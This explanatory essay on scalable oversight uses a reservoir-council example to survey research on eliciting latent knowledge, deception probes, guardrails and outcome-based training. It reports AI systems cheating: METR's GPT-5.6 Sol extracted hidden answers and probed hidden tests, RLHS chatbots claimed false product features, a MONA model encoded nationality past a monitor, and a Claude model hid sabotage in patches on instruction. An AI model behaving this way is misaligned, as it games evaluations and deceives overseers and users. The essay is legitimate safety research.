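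Researchers could test this by staging debates about new plans and waiting for the results. Using old plans, such as the American projects whose impact statements Culhane and colleagues audited, would be quicker, provided the judges don't know what happened. The debaters couldn't know either, but an AI system may have read about the results in training.

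## Can a reviewer borrow a better model?

If a council can't tell which of two hydrologists is right about next June, it could look for a model that predicts better than either of them. The engineers' software, which drew up the plan, may already contain one. The council could then judge the plan without understanding the valley, as long as it could get truthful answers from the software. If it doesn't trust software that the engineers control, it could consult a separate AI system built only to predict.

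### The diamond in the vault

Richens and colleagues proved that a reviewer can recover parts of a capable planner's model from its choices, but asking the planner questions would be more convenient. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) used a story about a diamond to explain why asking is difficult. In the version reproduced in *Core assumptions of ELK*, an AI system controls the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and devices for stopping thieves. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the cameras will show for a proposed sequence of actions. Another part searches for a sequence after which the diamond appears safe. The owners watch the predicted video and approve the plan if they like the ending.

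Some plans produce a video that looks fine even though the diamond is gone. For example, a thief might fix a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor has to account for the photograph, so it has the information the owners need, but the video doesn't show it. Unlike in the Wall experiments, where the planner exploited a false prediction, the prediction here is true, and the owners go wrong because it only covers what the camera will record.

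The owners could add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They want its answers to reflect the information in that state, but they might get a reporter that answers with whatever a person watching the video would believe. If the diamond is gone and a photograph over the lens hides this, that reporter would answer yes instead of no.

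Showing people all the data wouldn't always help. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone that measures its surroundings with a laser. Its operator receives the same measurements but can't interpret them, so the drone may have a much better idea of the shape and distance of nearby objects.

### Rewarding correct answers

An obvious way to train a reporter is to collect cases in which people know the right answer and reward the reporter for giving it. Suppose the council has records from 1,000 spring seasons at its own reservoir and others, and divers confirmed each time that the water gauge was right. A reporter that describes the water and one that describes the gauge would both score 1,000 out of 1,000. They disagree only when the gauge is wrong, and people can't provide the right answer for training if they haven't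 noticed the fault.

Mistakes in the training answers are worse. If the gauge had jammed in 30 of those springs and the council had recorded the reservoir as full each time, the reporter that describes the water would score 970 and the other would still score 1,000. Friedl and colleagues prove more generally that if the evaluator makes mistakes that an AI system can learn to predict, every system that performs as well as possible will imitate the evaluator.

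They also prove that perfect training answers don't guarantee an honest reporter. If the evaluator would make a mistake in some situation outside the training set, and the training method doesn't favor any particular system among those that do equally well in training, the method may produce the imitator. The proof shows that this risk exists, but not how large it is. Real training methods do favor some solutions over others, and the theorem wouldn't apply to one that reliably favored honest reporters. But favoring simple reporters could make the imitator more likely, because copying how a person reads a gauge may be easier than translating the predictor's knowledge.

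People could also keep some sensors back as a check. According to *Some hacky ELK ideas*, a post on the Alignment Forum, this works best if fooling those sensors takes different work from fooling the rest. The post also considers a thief who knows the whole system and might make every reading after the theft look normal. The predictor could still have recognised earlier signs of the planned tampering, but people wouldn't know what to look for.

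### Reading a model's internal activity

The impossibility theorem covers training that depends only on how a system behaves. Some researchers therefore examine the numbers a model computes while producing its answer. Alex Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the text. They then looked for the right answers using probes, simple formulas that classify these internal numbers. The errors lowered a measure of how well scores separate true statements from false ones, and the best probing method recovered 89% of that loss. It recovered 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe.

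*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) tested probes on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in situations such as concealing insider trading. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, the probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses. Even so, if one response in 1,000 were deceptive, the probes would raise about ten false alarms for every deceptive response they caught.

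Adam Karvonen and colleagues (2025) came closer to building a reporter. In *Activation Oracles*, they trained language models to take another model's internal activity as input and answer questions about it in ordinary English. On four tests, their best versions matched or beat earlier methods that read internal activity, and on three they beat every other method.

These results are good evidence that a model can hold information it doesn't state, and that outsiders can often find it. But the researchers could score the probes only because they already knew the right answers. A probe that had learned to detect what a well-informed person would believe might have passed the same tests. The council has no answer to check a probe against, because nobody can inspect the reservoir until June.

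### An AI built only to predict

Yoshua Bengio has proposed building the predictor separately, as a system he calls Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes its two parts: a world model that generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to calculate the probability of an answer. It would have no goals and take no actions. People could use it to help with research, or as a guardrail that estimates the harm an AI agent's proposed action would do and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

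Today's language models learn by imitating human writing and then, usually, by winning people's approval, but Scientist AI would do neither. If its data included an engineers' report that the dam's gates were sound, it would take as observed only that the engineers wrote this. The gates being sound would be one possible explanation for the report, and the engineers' wish to get their plan approved would be another. Its training would also be "consequence-invariant", meaning that nothing in it would depend on what happened after people used the system's answers. Training of this kind would not reward the system for telling the council what it wants to hear.

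In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue formally that such training is very unlikely to produce a predictor with dangerous hidden goals. Their guardrail compares the odds of harm if the system releases an output with the odds if it withholds the output. The two-metre plan, for example, raises the chance of a summer shortage from 5% to 15%, which multiplies the odds by about 3.4. To get a catastrophic plan past the guardrail, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that few possible predictors do this and that nothing in the training favours those that do.

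The argument covers hidden goals but not mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, which could also affect many answers at once. If the data contained nothing about ozone, the predictor would underestimate the harm from every product that used chlorofluorocarbons, even if it had no hidden goal. The guarantee is relative to what a perfect reasoner would conclude from the available data, and that conclusion may be false.

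Friedl and colleagues say their results apply to systems like Scientist AI as well as to agents. Scientist AI's designers hope to avoid the problem by favouring compact theories in which the truth of a statement and the reasons for writing it are separate causes. Training would then favour some systems over others that fit the data equally well, but nobody has shown that these are the right ones to favour.

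### Proofs of safety

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a broader family of designs called "guaranteed safe AI". Each has a world model, a safety specification that defines unacceptable outcomes, and a verifier that checks whether a proposed action or policy could lead to them. For the reservoir, the specification might limit the chance of a summer shortage to 20% and also limit the speed of the flow past the village. The verifier would then have to show that, according to the world model, a schedule stays within both limits.

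A council that trusted the verifier could accept the result without following the calculation. The result would still be only as good as the world model, and someone would still have to include the village in the specification. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, noted that some safety-critical systems already have quantitative guarantees, but called it an open question whether and how anyone could extend them to AI with human-level abilities.

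Scientist AI was also still under development in 2026. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio launched in 2025 to build it, has received C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that LawZero's immediate aim is a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models. The formal argument specifies what the step separating claims from facts must achieve, but doesn't include a finished algorithm for it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to test the argument's assumptions but doesn't report results from them.

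### Acting on the most worrying theory

A single probability can hide a disagreement between theories. The 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues compares the problem to a committee whose members' theories all fit the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee votes, the majority may overrule that member. If it acts on the highest estimate of harm that any member gives, it can't underestimate the danger, but one member with a far-fetched theory can block any plan. The paper proposes ignoring theories that have become too implausible and acting on the most worrying of the rest.

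Suppose the council is considering three theories about its reservoir:

| Theory | Probability that it is true | Chance the reservoir won't refill |
|---|---|---|
| Springs are as wet as they used to be | 70% | 20% |
| Snow now melts too early | 25% | 35% |
| A long drought has begun | 5% | 60% |

The average chance that the reservoir won't refill is about 26%. The two-metre plan is worth approving if this chance is below 40%, so a council that used the average would approve it.

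To apply the cautious rule, the council lists the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those above it. The drought theory's share is 5%. With α at 0.1, the council drops the drought theory, acts on 35% and approves the plan. With α at 0.01, it keeps all three theories, acts on 60% and rejects the plan.

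Bengio and colleagues prove that a small enough α provides a guarantee. Let p be the probability that the council gave the true theory before it saw any data. If α is less than δ × p, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory never drops off the list, however much data the council collects. As long as it stays on the list,

true chance of harm ≤ highest chance of harm according to any theory on the list

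If the council initially gave each theory a probability of one third and wants 95% confidence, α must be below 0.05/3, or about 0.017. The council must therefore keep the drought theory and reject the plan. With a thousand equally probable theories, α would need to be below 0.00005, and the council would have to take some very unlikely theories seriously.

The researchers tested the rule on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers, which exploded if it paid out too much. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the player rarely died but won very little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the player often died. At values in between, it did about as well as averaging the theories. Even a guardrail given the true theory let many players die when it allowed a 10% risk of death per turn, because taking that risk on 25 turns gives a 93% chance of dying.

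If the true theory isn't on the list, the guarantee no longer holds. More data will then favour the theories that best predict the observations, but these may predict harm badly even if they predict ordinary springs well. Suppose all three of the council's theories assume that the gates close properly, but one gate leaks and the true chance of not refilling is 50%. With α at 0.1, the council will approve the plan because it puts that chance at only 35%. With α at 0.01, it will reject the plan, but only because the drought theory happens to overestimate the chance.

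Bengio and colleagues (2025) accept that nobody can search every possible theory. They compare the search to finding all the world's mountains with poor eyesight and an altimeter. They suggest that the system include every theory scientists have already proposed. This would have helped a council that had never heard of early snowmelt, but not a buyer of air conditioners in 1950, because scientists had not yet proposed the relevant theory.

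The problem of the fooled camera also applies here. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when the instruments record harm. While the instruments work, the two theories make identical predictions, so no amount of data can favour the first. With a small enough α, the reviewer keeps both. If tampering with the instruments counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can try to block the first plan that would tamper with them.

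### Cautious oversight by weaker models

Reviewers without access to a better model could instead combine several weak opinions and fall back on a safe alternative when those opinions are worrying. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, developed a way to decide how cautious such reviewers should be. Each overseer scores the proposed action and the safe alternative, and the differences between the two scores are added up across all the overseers. The system then chooses the action with the highest value of

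usefulness − λ × total difference in scores

A higher λ makes the system more cautious. After each action, the system adds a fixed step size times (harm − target) to λ, where harm is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it didn't. With a target of 5%, one harmful action raises λ as much as 19 harmless ones lower it. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm can't exceed the target, even if an adversary chooses the situations, as long as the safe alternative is safe and the overseers never give an action exactly the same scores as the alternative.

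The test used 300 real software problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each problem, each with a different amount of effort. About half the time, it was told to hide a security weakness in the most thorough patch. The patch written with the least effort was the safe alternative. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed the patches, and each copy could also see four random files from the project.

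| Rule | Sabotaged patches chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the safe alternative | 0% | 12.0% |
| Oversight with a 1% target | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Oversight with a 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Oversight with a 20% target | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Always choose the most thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

Oversight with a 5% target left 43 problems solved, compared with 87 without oversight and 36 with the safe alternative. This cut the number of solutions by about half, although some of the lost solutions contained a hidden weakness and were rightly blocked.

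The overseers' judgement seems to have contributed very little. If the system had ignored them, chosen the most thorough patch for a random one in eleven problems, and used the safe alternative for the rest, it would also have chosen sabotaged patches 5% of the time on average, and would have solved about 41 problems, roughly two fewer than with the overseers. The method kept to its target mainly because the researchers reported after each choice whether the patch was sabotaged, which they knew because they had ordered the sabotage.

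Caution interfered much less with performance in a text adventure game where the harm was unethical behaviour. With a 15% target, violations fell from 21.5% of moves to 12.7%, and the average score was 55.5, compared with 54.0 without oversight. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is less suitable for very rare catastrophes. A council can't manage the risk of a dam collapse by setting a target rate and adjusting its caution after each collapse.

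### Predicting the results of research

AI systems can already predict some plans' results better than experts can. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2025) tested this with pairs of research ideas with the same aim, such as two ways of bypassing a chatbot's safeguards. The task was to predict which idea would score better on a set of benchmarks. They trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs with known results, let it look up earlier papers, and tested it on pairs published after the original model's training data ended.

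On ideas about language processing, the system was right 64.4% of the time, while 25 human experts were right 48.9% of the time, about chance. Over the full set of 1,585 pairs, the system was right 77% of the time. Without the special training, OpenAI's o3 did no better than chance, even when it could look up the same papers. So the system's advantage seems to have come from studying thousands of past results rather than from general ability.

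This is close to what a reviewer does when ranking two plans, and a funding body could probably use such a system to choose between proposals. But published ideas may be easier to predict than proposals in general. On unpublished ideas, accuracy was 63.6%, so more than a third of the rankings were wrong. The experiment compared benchmark scores, which don't measure whether a project would do harm.

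### Judging the model instead of the plan

The 2025 proposal for Scientist AI would require the guardrail to be "at least as cognitively capable as the AI it guards". Its designers thus largely accept that judging a plan takes a model as good as the planner's, and deny only that a person must have that model.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) asks why anyone would use the untrusted planner if a trustworthy system of equal ability were available at a similar cost. This is a good objection if one organisation controls both systems, but it is weaker if other companies will deploy powerful agents anyway, as Bengio expects. A regulator who can't stop a company from building an agent may still be able to require a guardrail.

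The council would still have to decide whether to trust the predictor, but this can be much easier than judging the plan. One predictor can serve thousands of reviewers, so it is worth testing far more thoroughly than any council could examine a single proposal. The tests also don't require much knowledge of rivers. One is to check whether about 30% of the events the predictor gave a 30% chance actually happened, which is how people judge weather forecasters without studying meteorology.

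A predictor can pass that test without helping anyone choose between plans. If reservoirs fail to refill in 30% of years, for example, it can pass by answering "30%" every time. So the council also has to check that the forecasts change correctly when the plan does. Forecasts of rare disasters are even harder to check. If a predictor rates 300 plans as safe and none of them ends in disaster, the council can conclude with 95% confidence only that the disaster rate among such plans is below about 1%. And a reporter that tells people what they would have believed anyway can still succeed on the questions they can check.

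For these reasons, *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one part of a system that also includes independent verification and operational controls. Debate might also help, since a second AI could challenge the predictor's explanations. But the council still has to choose the questions, and even a perfectly honest predictor may not mention the surge through the village if nobody asks about it.

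## Can plans be judged by their results instead?

The council could also just try the plan. The argument that a reviewer needs a model as good as the planner's assumes that the reviewer decides before anyone acts, with only predictions to go on. If the engineers lower the reservoir for one spring and then come back for another vote, the council can look at what happened. Reviewers can judge a plan by its results or a planner by its record, and developers can use results to train AI systems that propose plans.

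### One spring with less water

Even if a gate leaks, trying the two-metre plan for a year would cost the town only £200,000 more on average than leaving the reservoir alone. A leak would also show up quickly, because the water level would keep falling after the engineers shut the gates. Anyone with a gauge could see this, so the council could find out whether a gate leaks without forecasting anything.

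Judging the plan by its floods and shortages would take much longer. 81% of years have neither when the gates are sound, and 71% have neither when one leaks, so the council would learn almost nothing from a first year without a flood or shortage. Counting the years when the reservoir fails to refill is more informative, but still slow. Suppose the council drops the plan if this happens in four or more of the first ten years. It will drop a sound plan 35% of the time and keep one with a leaking gate 17% of the time.

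A bad first year can also make a good plan look worse than it is. Suppose the council can't inspect the gate and thinks there is a 30% chance that it leaks. A shortage in the first summer should raise that estimate to about 42%. The average chance of not refilling is then 38%, which is still below the 40% at which the plan stops being worthwhile. The council should therefore continue with the plan, though that would probably be hard to explain to residents who had run out of water.

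Psychologists call this kind of mistake outcome bias. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey (1988) asked students to judge decisions such as a doctor's choice to go ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The students rated the decision more highly when the patient survived than when the patient died, although they were told the same risks in both cases. This is plainly an error for a reviewer who knows everything the planner knew. But a council that knows less than its engineers has some reason to think worse of a plan after a bad result, because the result may reflect something the engineers knew or should have known. In the example, that reason changes the estimated chance of a leak by 12 percentage points, which isn't enough to change the decision.

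### Research ideas before and after the experiments

Results are most useful when even experts predict badly. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas for new ways of prompting language models. People had proposed 19 of the ideas, and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet the other 24. Experts had rated all of them in an earlier study. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on one randomly assigned idea and wrote a short paper. Four or five experts then rated the finished work without knowing where the idea came from.

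| Average rating out of 10 | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

A funding body that relied on the first ratings would have preferred the AI's ideas. After the experiments, the human ideas scored higher, although with only 43 projects this lead could be due to chance. The AI ideas' scores fell more than the human ideas' scores, and that difference is statistically significant.

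The first ratings also barely separated good ideas from bad ones within each group. The correlation between expected and actual effectiveness was 0.17 for the AI's ideas and 0.02 for the human ones (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). Noisy ratings and small samples push such figures towards zero, so the experts' foresight may have been a little better than this. The experts worked in the same field as the human planners, so they weren't at a disadvantage to them. Si and colleagues found that in the first round the experts had often assumed the method would work, and had rarely noticed missing comparisons or high running costs.

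Getting the better ratings cost about $2,700 per idea in researchers' pay, at $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, not counting computing. A funding body with a thousand proposals can't afford to carry them all out to choose ten.

### The air conditioner test

Buyers of an air conditioner soon learn that it blows cold air, but Wentworth argued in 2022 that they can use one for years and still miss a serious fault. Many portable models have only one hose. They take in air from the room, cool some of it, and use the rest to carry heat out of the window. Warm outdoor air then leaks into the house to replace the air that was blown out. A second hose would prevent this by supplying outdoor air to carry the heat away.

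In *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds*, Wentworth reported that the top-rated new air conditioner he could find on Amazon had one hose and averaged 4.7 out of 5 stars. None of the reviews he saw mentioned the warm air. Buyers felt the cold air in front of the machine and didn't think to blame it if other rooms stayed hot.

Christiano thought Wentworth was trusting a clever argument over many people's experience. He estimated the loss as follows:

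share of cooling lost = (outdoor temperature − indoor temperature) / (exhaust temperature − indoor temperature)

If it is 32°C outdoors and 27°C indoors, and the exhaust is 54°C, the machine loses about a fifth of its cooling. Christiano also pointed to official ratings that were supposed to account for the leaking air. Wentworth looked them up and found that 80% of the rating came from a test in which the outdoor air was only 1.6°C warmer than the room, so leaks hardly mattered.

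Wentworth proposed to settle the question by attaching a cardboard duct to his one-hose air conditioner. *Preregistration* recorded the predictions. Wentworth was about 90% confident that a second hose would increase the temperature difference between the room and outdoors by at least half, and his central guess was that the difference would double. Christiano expected an increase of 33% to 43%. Wentworth then hung thermometers around the room and published the measurements in *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion*.

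| Fan speed | Room cooler than outdoors, one hose | Room cooler than outdoors, two hoses | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 11.4°C | 12.6°C | 10% |
| High | 10.4°C | 12.3°C | 19% |

Both men were wrong, but most of the temperature difference in the table didn't come from the air conditioner. With the machine off, the room was still 7.3°C cooler than outdoors, perhaps because the neighbouring rooms were cool. Wentworth compared the room's temperature with the machine on and off, and found that on the high setting one hose had cooled it by 1.4°C and two hoses by 2.8°C. That matched his original guess, but he hadn't planned this comparison, and he had run the machine-off test in the evening, when it was cooler outside. Subtracting 7.3°C from every figure in the table instead gives increases of roughly 30% and 60%.

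A reviewer with a dozen thermometers could put the benefit of a second hose anywhere between 10% and 100%, depending on what would have happened in the room without the machine. An ordinary buyer has the same problem, without the temperature readings. Judging a plan by its result requires knowing what would have happened otherwise, and working that out takes a model. Similarly, the council could run the two-metre plan for twenty years without learning that the schedule the engineers left out would have been better.

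The buyers may still have been right to be satisfied. One commenter, who had designed consumer products, noted that the one-hose machine had cooled the room to about 19°C on a hot day, and that anyone who wanted a two-hose model could buy one. Wentworth answered that a hose costs at most $20 and the machine $300 to $500, so buyers who understood the fault would pay to fix it. He also agreed that he had picked the example because it suited his argument, so it is weak evidence about how common such faults are.

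### Good records from ignorant forecasters

Judging planners by their records over many cases reduces the role of luck. The council could test its engineers for calibration, as weather forecasters are tested. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about rivers can pass this test in the long run, however the rivers behave.

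A simpler method that Foster published a year later shows how. The forecaster uses only round figures (0%, 10%, 20% and so on) and keeps a tally of the results for each. Suppose reservoirs have failed more than 30% of the time after forecasts of 30%, and less than 40% of the time after forecasts of 40%. The forecaster then picks one of these two figures at random for the next spring. A failure would improve the record for 40% and worsen it for 30%, and a full reservoir would do the reverse. Since the weather can't depend on the random choice, the errors largely cancel over time, until the forecasts are right to within about the gap between neighbouring figures. The forecaster can always find a neighbouring pair like this unless one figure already has a perfect record, because a forecast of 0% can't be too high and a forecast of 100% can't be too low.

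Alvaro Sandroni extended the result in 2003 to a very wide class of tests. Suppose anyone who reports the true probabilities passes a test at least 95% of the time, whatever those probabilities are. Now imagine a game in which an opponent picks the probabilities and the forecaster picks the forecasts. A forecaster who knew how the opponent would pick could pass at least 95% of the time by reporting the truth. The minimax theorem, a basic result in game theory, then implies that a forecaster who knows nothing about the opponent's choice can also pass at least 95% of the time, whatever that choice is, by choosing forecasts at random in the right way. Such a test has "essentially no capacity to reject a strategic expert", in the words of *A nonmanipulable test* (2009). Theorists have found tests that avoid the problem, but these need more than the forecasts and the outcomes.

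Few engineers will go to this much trouble to fool a council. An easier way to get a good record is to forecast the long-run average every year, but a council can detect this by comparing rival forecasters. Suppose a reservoir fails to refill in 6 of 20 springs, once after ten snowy winters and five times after ten with little snow. One forecaster says 30% every year. Another says 10% after snowy winters and 50% after the others. Judged separately, both have perfect records. But in the ten years when the second forecaster said 50%, the reservoir failed half the time, so the first forecaster's 30% was too low.

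Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart turned this idea into a formal test called cross-calibration. According to *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019), they proved that a forecaster who reports the true probabilities is certain to pass in the long run, whatever the rivals report. An ignorant forecaster tested beside an informed one can pass only in a set of cases that is small in a technical sense. Another approach compares the probability that each forecaster's figures gave to the actual results. In the example, the second forecaster's figures gave them nearly eight times the probability that the first's did.

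The council can make either comparison without understanding snow, but one of the rivals has to understand it. If both rivals pass the test or both fail it, the comparison is inconclusive, as *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) notes. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) looks instead for contracts, with payments that depend on the results, that an expert would accept and a charlatan would turn down.

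### When the planner can change the score

An AI agent can often interfere with whatever decides its score, whereas a weather forecaster can't change the weather. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, tried to estimate the length of software task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time, based on how long the tasks take skilled people. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. It caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In others it built exploits into its early submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

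| How METR counted cheating | Length of task completed half the time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not reported |

The highest figure is almost seven working weeks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, and the lowest is about a day and a half. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it considered none of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

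METR could produce the lowest figure only because it had looked at how the model got its results and detected the cheating. Any cheating it missed would have counted as success, and a reviewer who looked only at results could not tell well-hidden cheating from honest success. METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

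### Training with simulated hindsight

Training an AI system on results makes the choice of result even more important, because the system will learn to produce whatever earns the reward. When people rate a chatbot's advice at the end of a conversation, they are rating the effects they expect it to have. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared these ratings with ones people give after learning how things turned out.

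They trained chatbots to advise shoppers. In a typical task, the customer needs a television with 8K resolution and can choose one of three models or buy nothing. Only the chatbot can see the table of features, so the customer has to ask about them. A larger language model played the customers and rated the chatbot. In one version, it gave the rating straight after deciding what to buy. In the other, it was shown a simulated outcome before giving the rating, such as the television turning out not to be 8K.

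A choice scored −1 if the product failed the customer's requirement and 0 if the customer bought nothing. If the product was suitable, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. When the chatbots were trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while this score fell, because the chatbots learned to claim features the products didn't have. The researchers then tested two versions of a Llama 3 chatbot on 200 people.

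| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots about the same right after deciding, although one was leading most of its customers to buy things they would regret. This is a strong case for judging advice by its results.

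The outcomes used in training were simulated, however, so they were predictions too. Liang and colleagues argue that an inaccurate simulator does little harm, because what the chatbot tells the customer can't change the simulated outcome, so it has nothing to gain from lying. Removing that incentive doesn't make the simulator accurate. For a television, the simulator only had to report whether the product met a stated requirement. Training an adviser on reservoirs in the same way would require a simulator that could predict how much water there will be in June. Liang and colleagues accept that a simple simulation may not be enough when effects unfold over many stages.

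### Training without results

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose nearly the opposite. They worry that a very capable agent rewarded for results will find a series of steps that produces good scores in a way nobody wants and nobody can detect. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this by giving each step credit for everything that follows:

credit for a step = reward now + expected later rewards

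MONA replaces the last term:

credit for a step = reward now + overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be, made without seeing its results. The agent gains nothing from preparing a trick that would work later, unless the overseer also approves of the preparation.

In one experiment, a Gemini model had to write tests for a small program and then write the program, earning rewards for correct tests and for passing them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, then write programs that passed them but failed proper tests. Under MONA, with the same rewards, it got lower scores on its own tests but wrote better programs.

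In another experiment, the model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, and then decided from the rewritten version alone. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always indicated the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its rewrite. It described the finances of an English applicant more doubtfully than those of an otherwise identical Welsh one, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality almost never flagged this. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality made no difference to its decisions.

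Farquhar and colleagues then tried basing the approval on results, by letting a fixed copy of the model finish each application and using the outcome as the approval for the first step. The hidden messages came back. For MONA to work, the overseer has to approve steps because they seem likely to help, rather than because they turned out to help. Reviewers who turned to results to avoid predicting would therefore still have to predict at every step.

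The overseer's predictions don't have to be very good. In a simple grid game, the agent could still learn the intended behaviour from estimates with random errors, though it learned more reliably from better ones. When the estimates were poor, it also had to consider some later rewards, and considering too many brought the cheating back. The overseer also only has to recognise a useful step, not think of it.

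However, the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that DeepMind's AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players took it for a blunder and later called it brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably never have found it, because no overseer would have approved it. The method gives up good strategies that people can't follow in order to avoid bad ones. It also doesn't prevent tricks that take a single step, such as writing a program that contains the expected answers or giving an explanation that misleads the overseer. The researchers don't recommend it for today's systems.

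They do think that basing approval on foresight will be safer than basing it on hindsight for AI systems much more capable than people. The shopping experiment seems to suggest the opposite, but the two agents controlled different things. The chatbot could change what customers expected, but not whether the television was 8K, so rewarding the outcome was safer. The loan model could shape the information that a later decision depended on, so rewarding the outcome gave it an incentive to cheat. To choose between the methods, a reviewer has to know whether a planner can influence people's expectations or the information used in later decisions, and a capable planner may be able to influence both.

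### Results that come too late

The trial spring was low-risk because the council could go back to the old schedule the following year. But that wouldn't undo the damage if lowering the water made the reservoir's banks slump and harmed the dam. Before trying a plan that could do something irreversible, a reviewer has to be confident that the worst result would be bearable. This still requires a prediction, but often an easier one than estimating the plan's value, because an upper limit on the damage may be enough. Lowering the water by only half a metre at first would reduce the risk, but it wouldn't show whether the banks would hold at two metres.

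Delay causes a different problem, because the reviewer has to judge new plans before seeing the results of earlier ones. If a council approves one plan a year and each does harm that takes twenty years to appear, it will have approved twenty plans before it sees harm from the first. For the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, the wait was about forty years.

Waiting doesn't help if nobody looks for the problem. Wentworth made this point about the air conditioner, saying that a few more summers would not make its buyers notice the warm air. Christiano agreed that people can paper over problems even with plenty of time, but doubted that this was an example. The wells in Bangladesh were a much more serious case. A laboratory could have found the arsenic in water from the first wells without any forecasting, but the planners didn't know to look for it.
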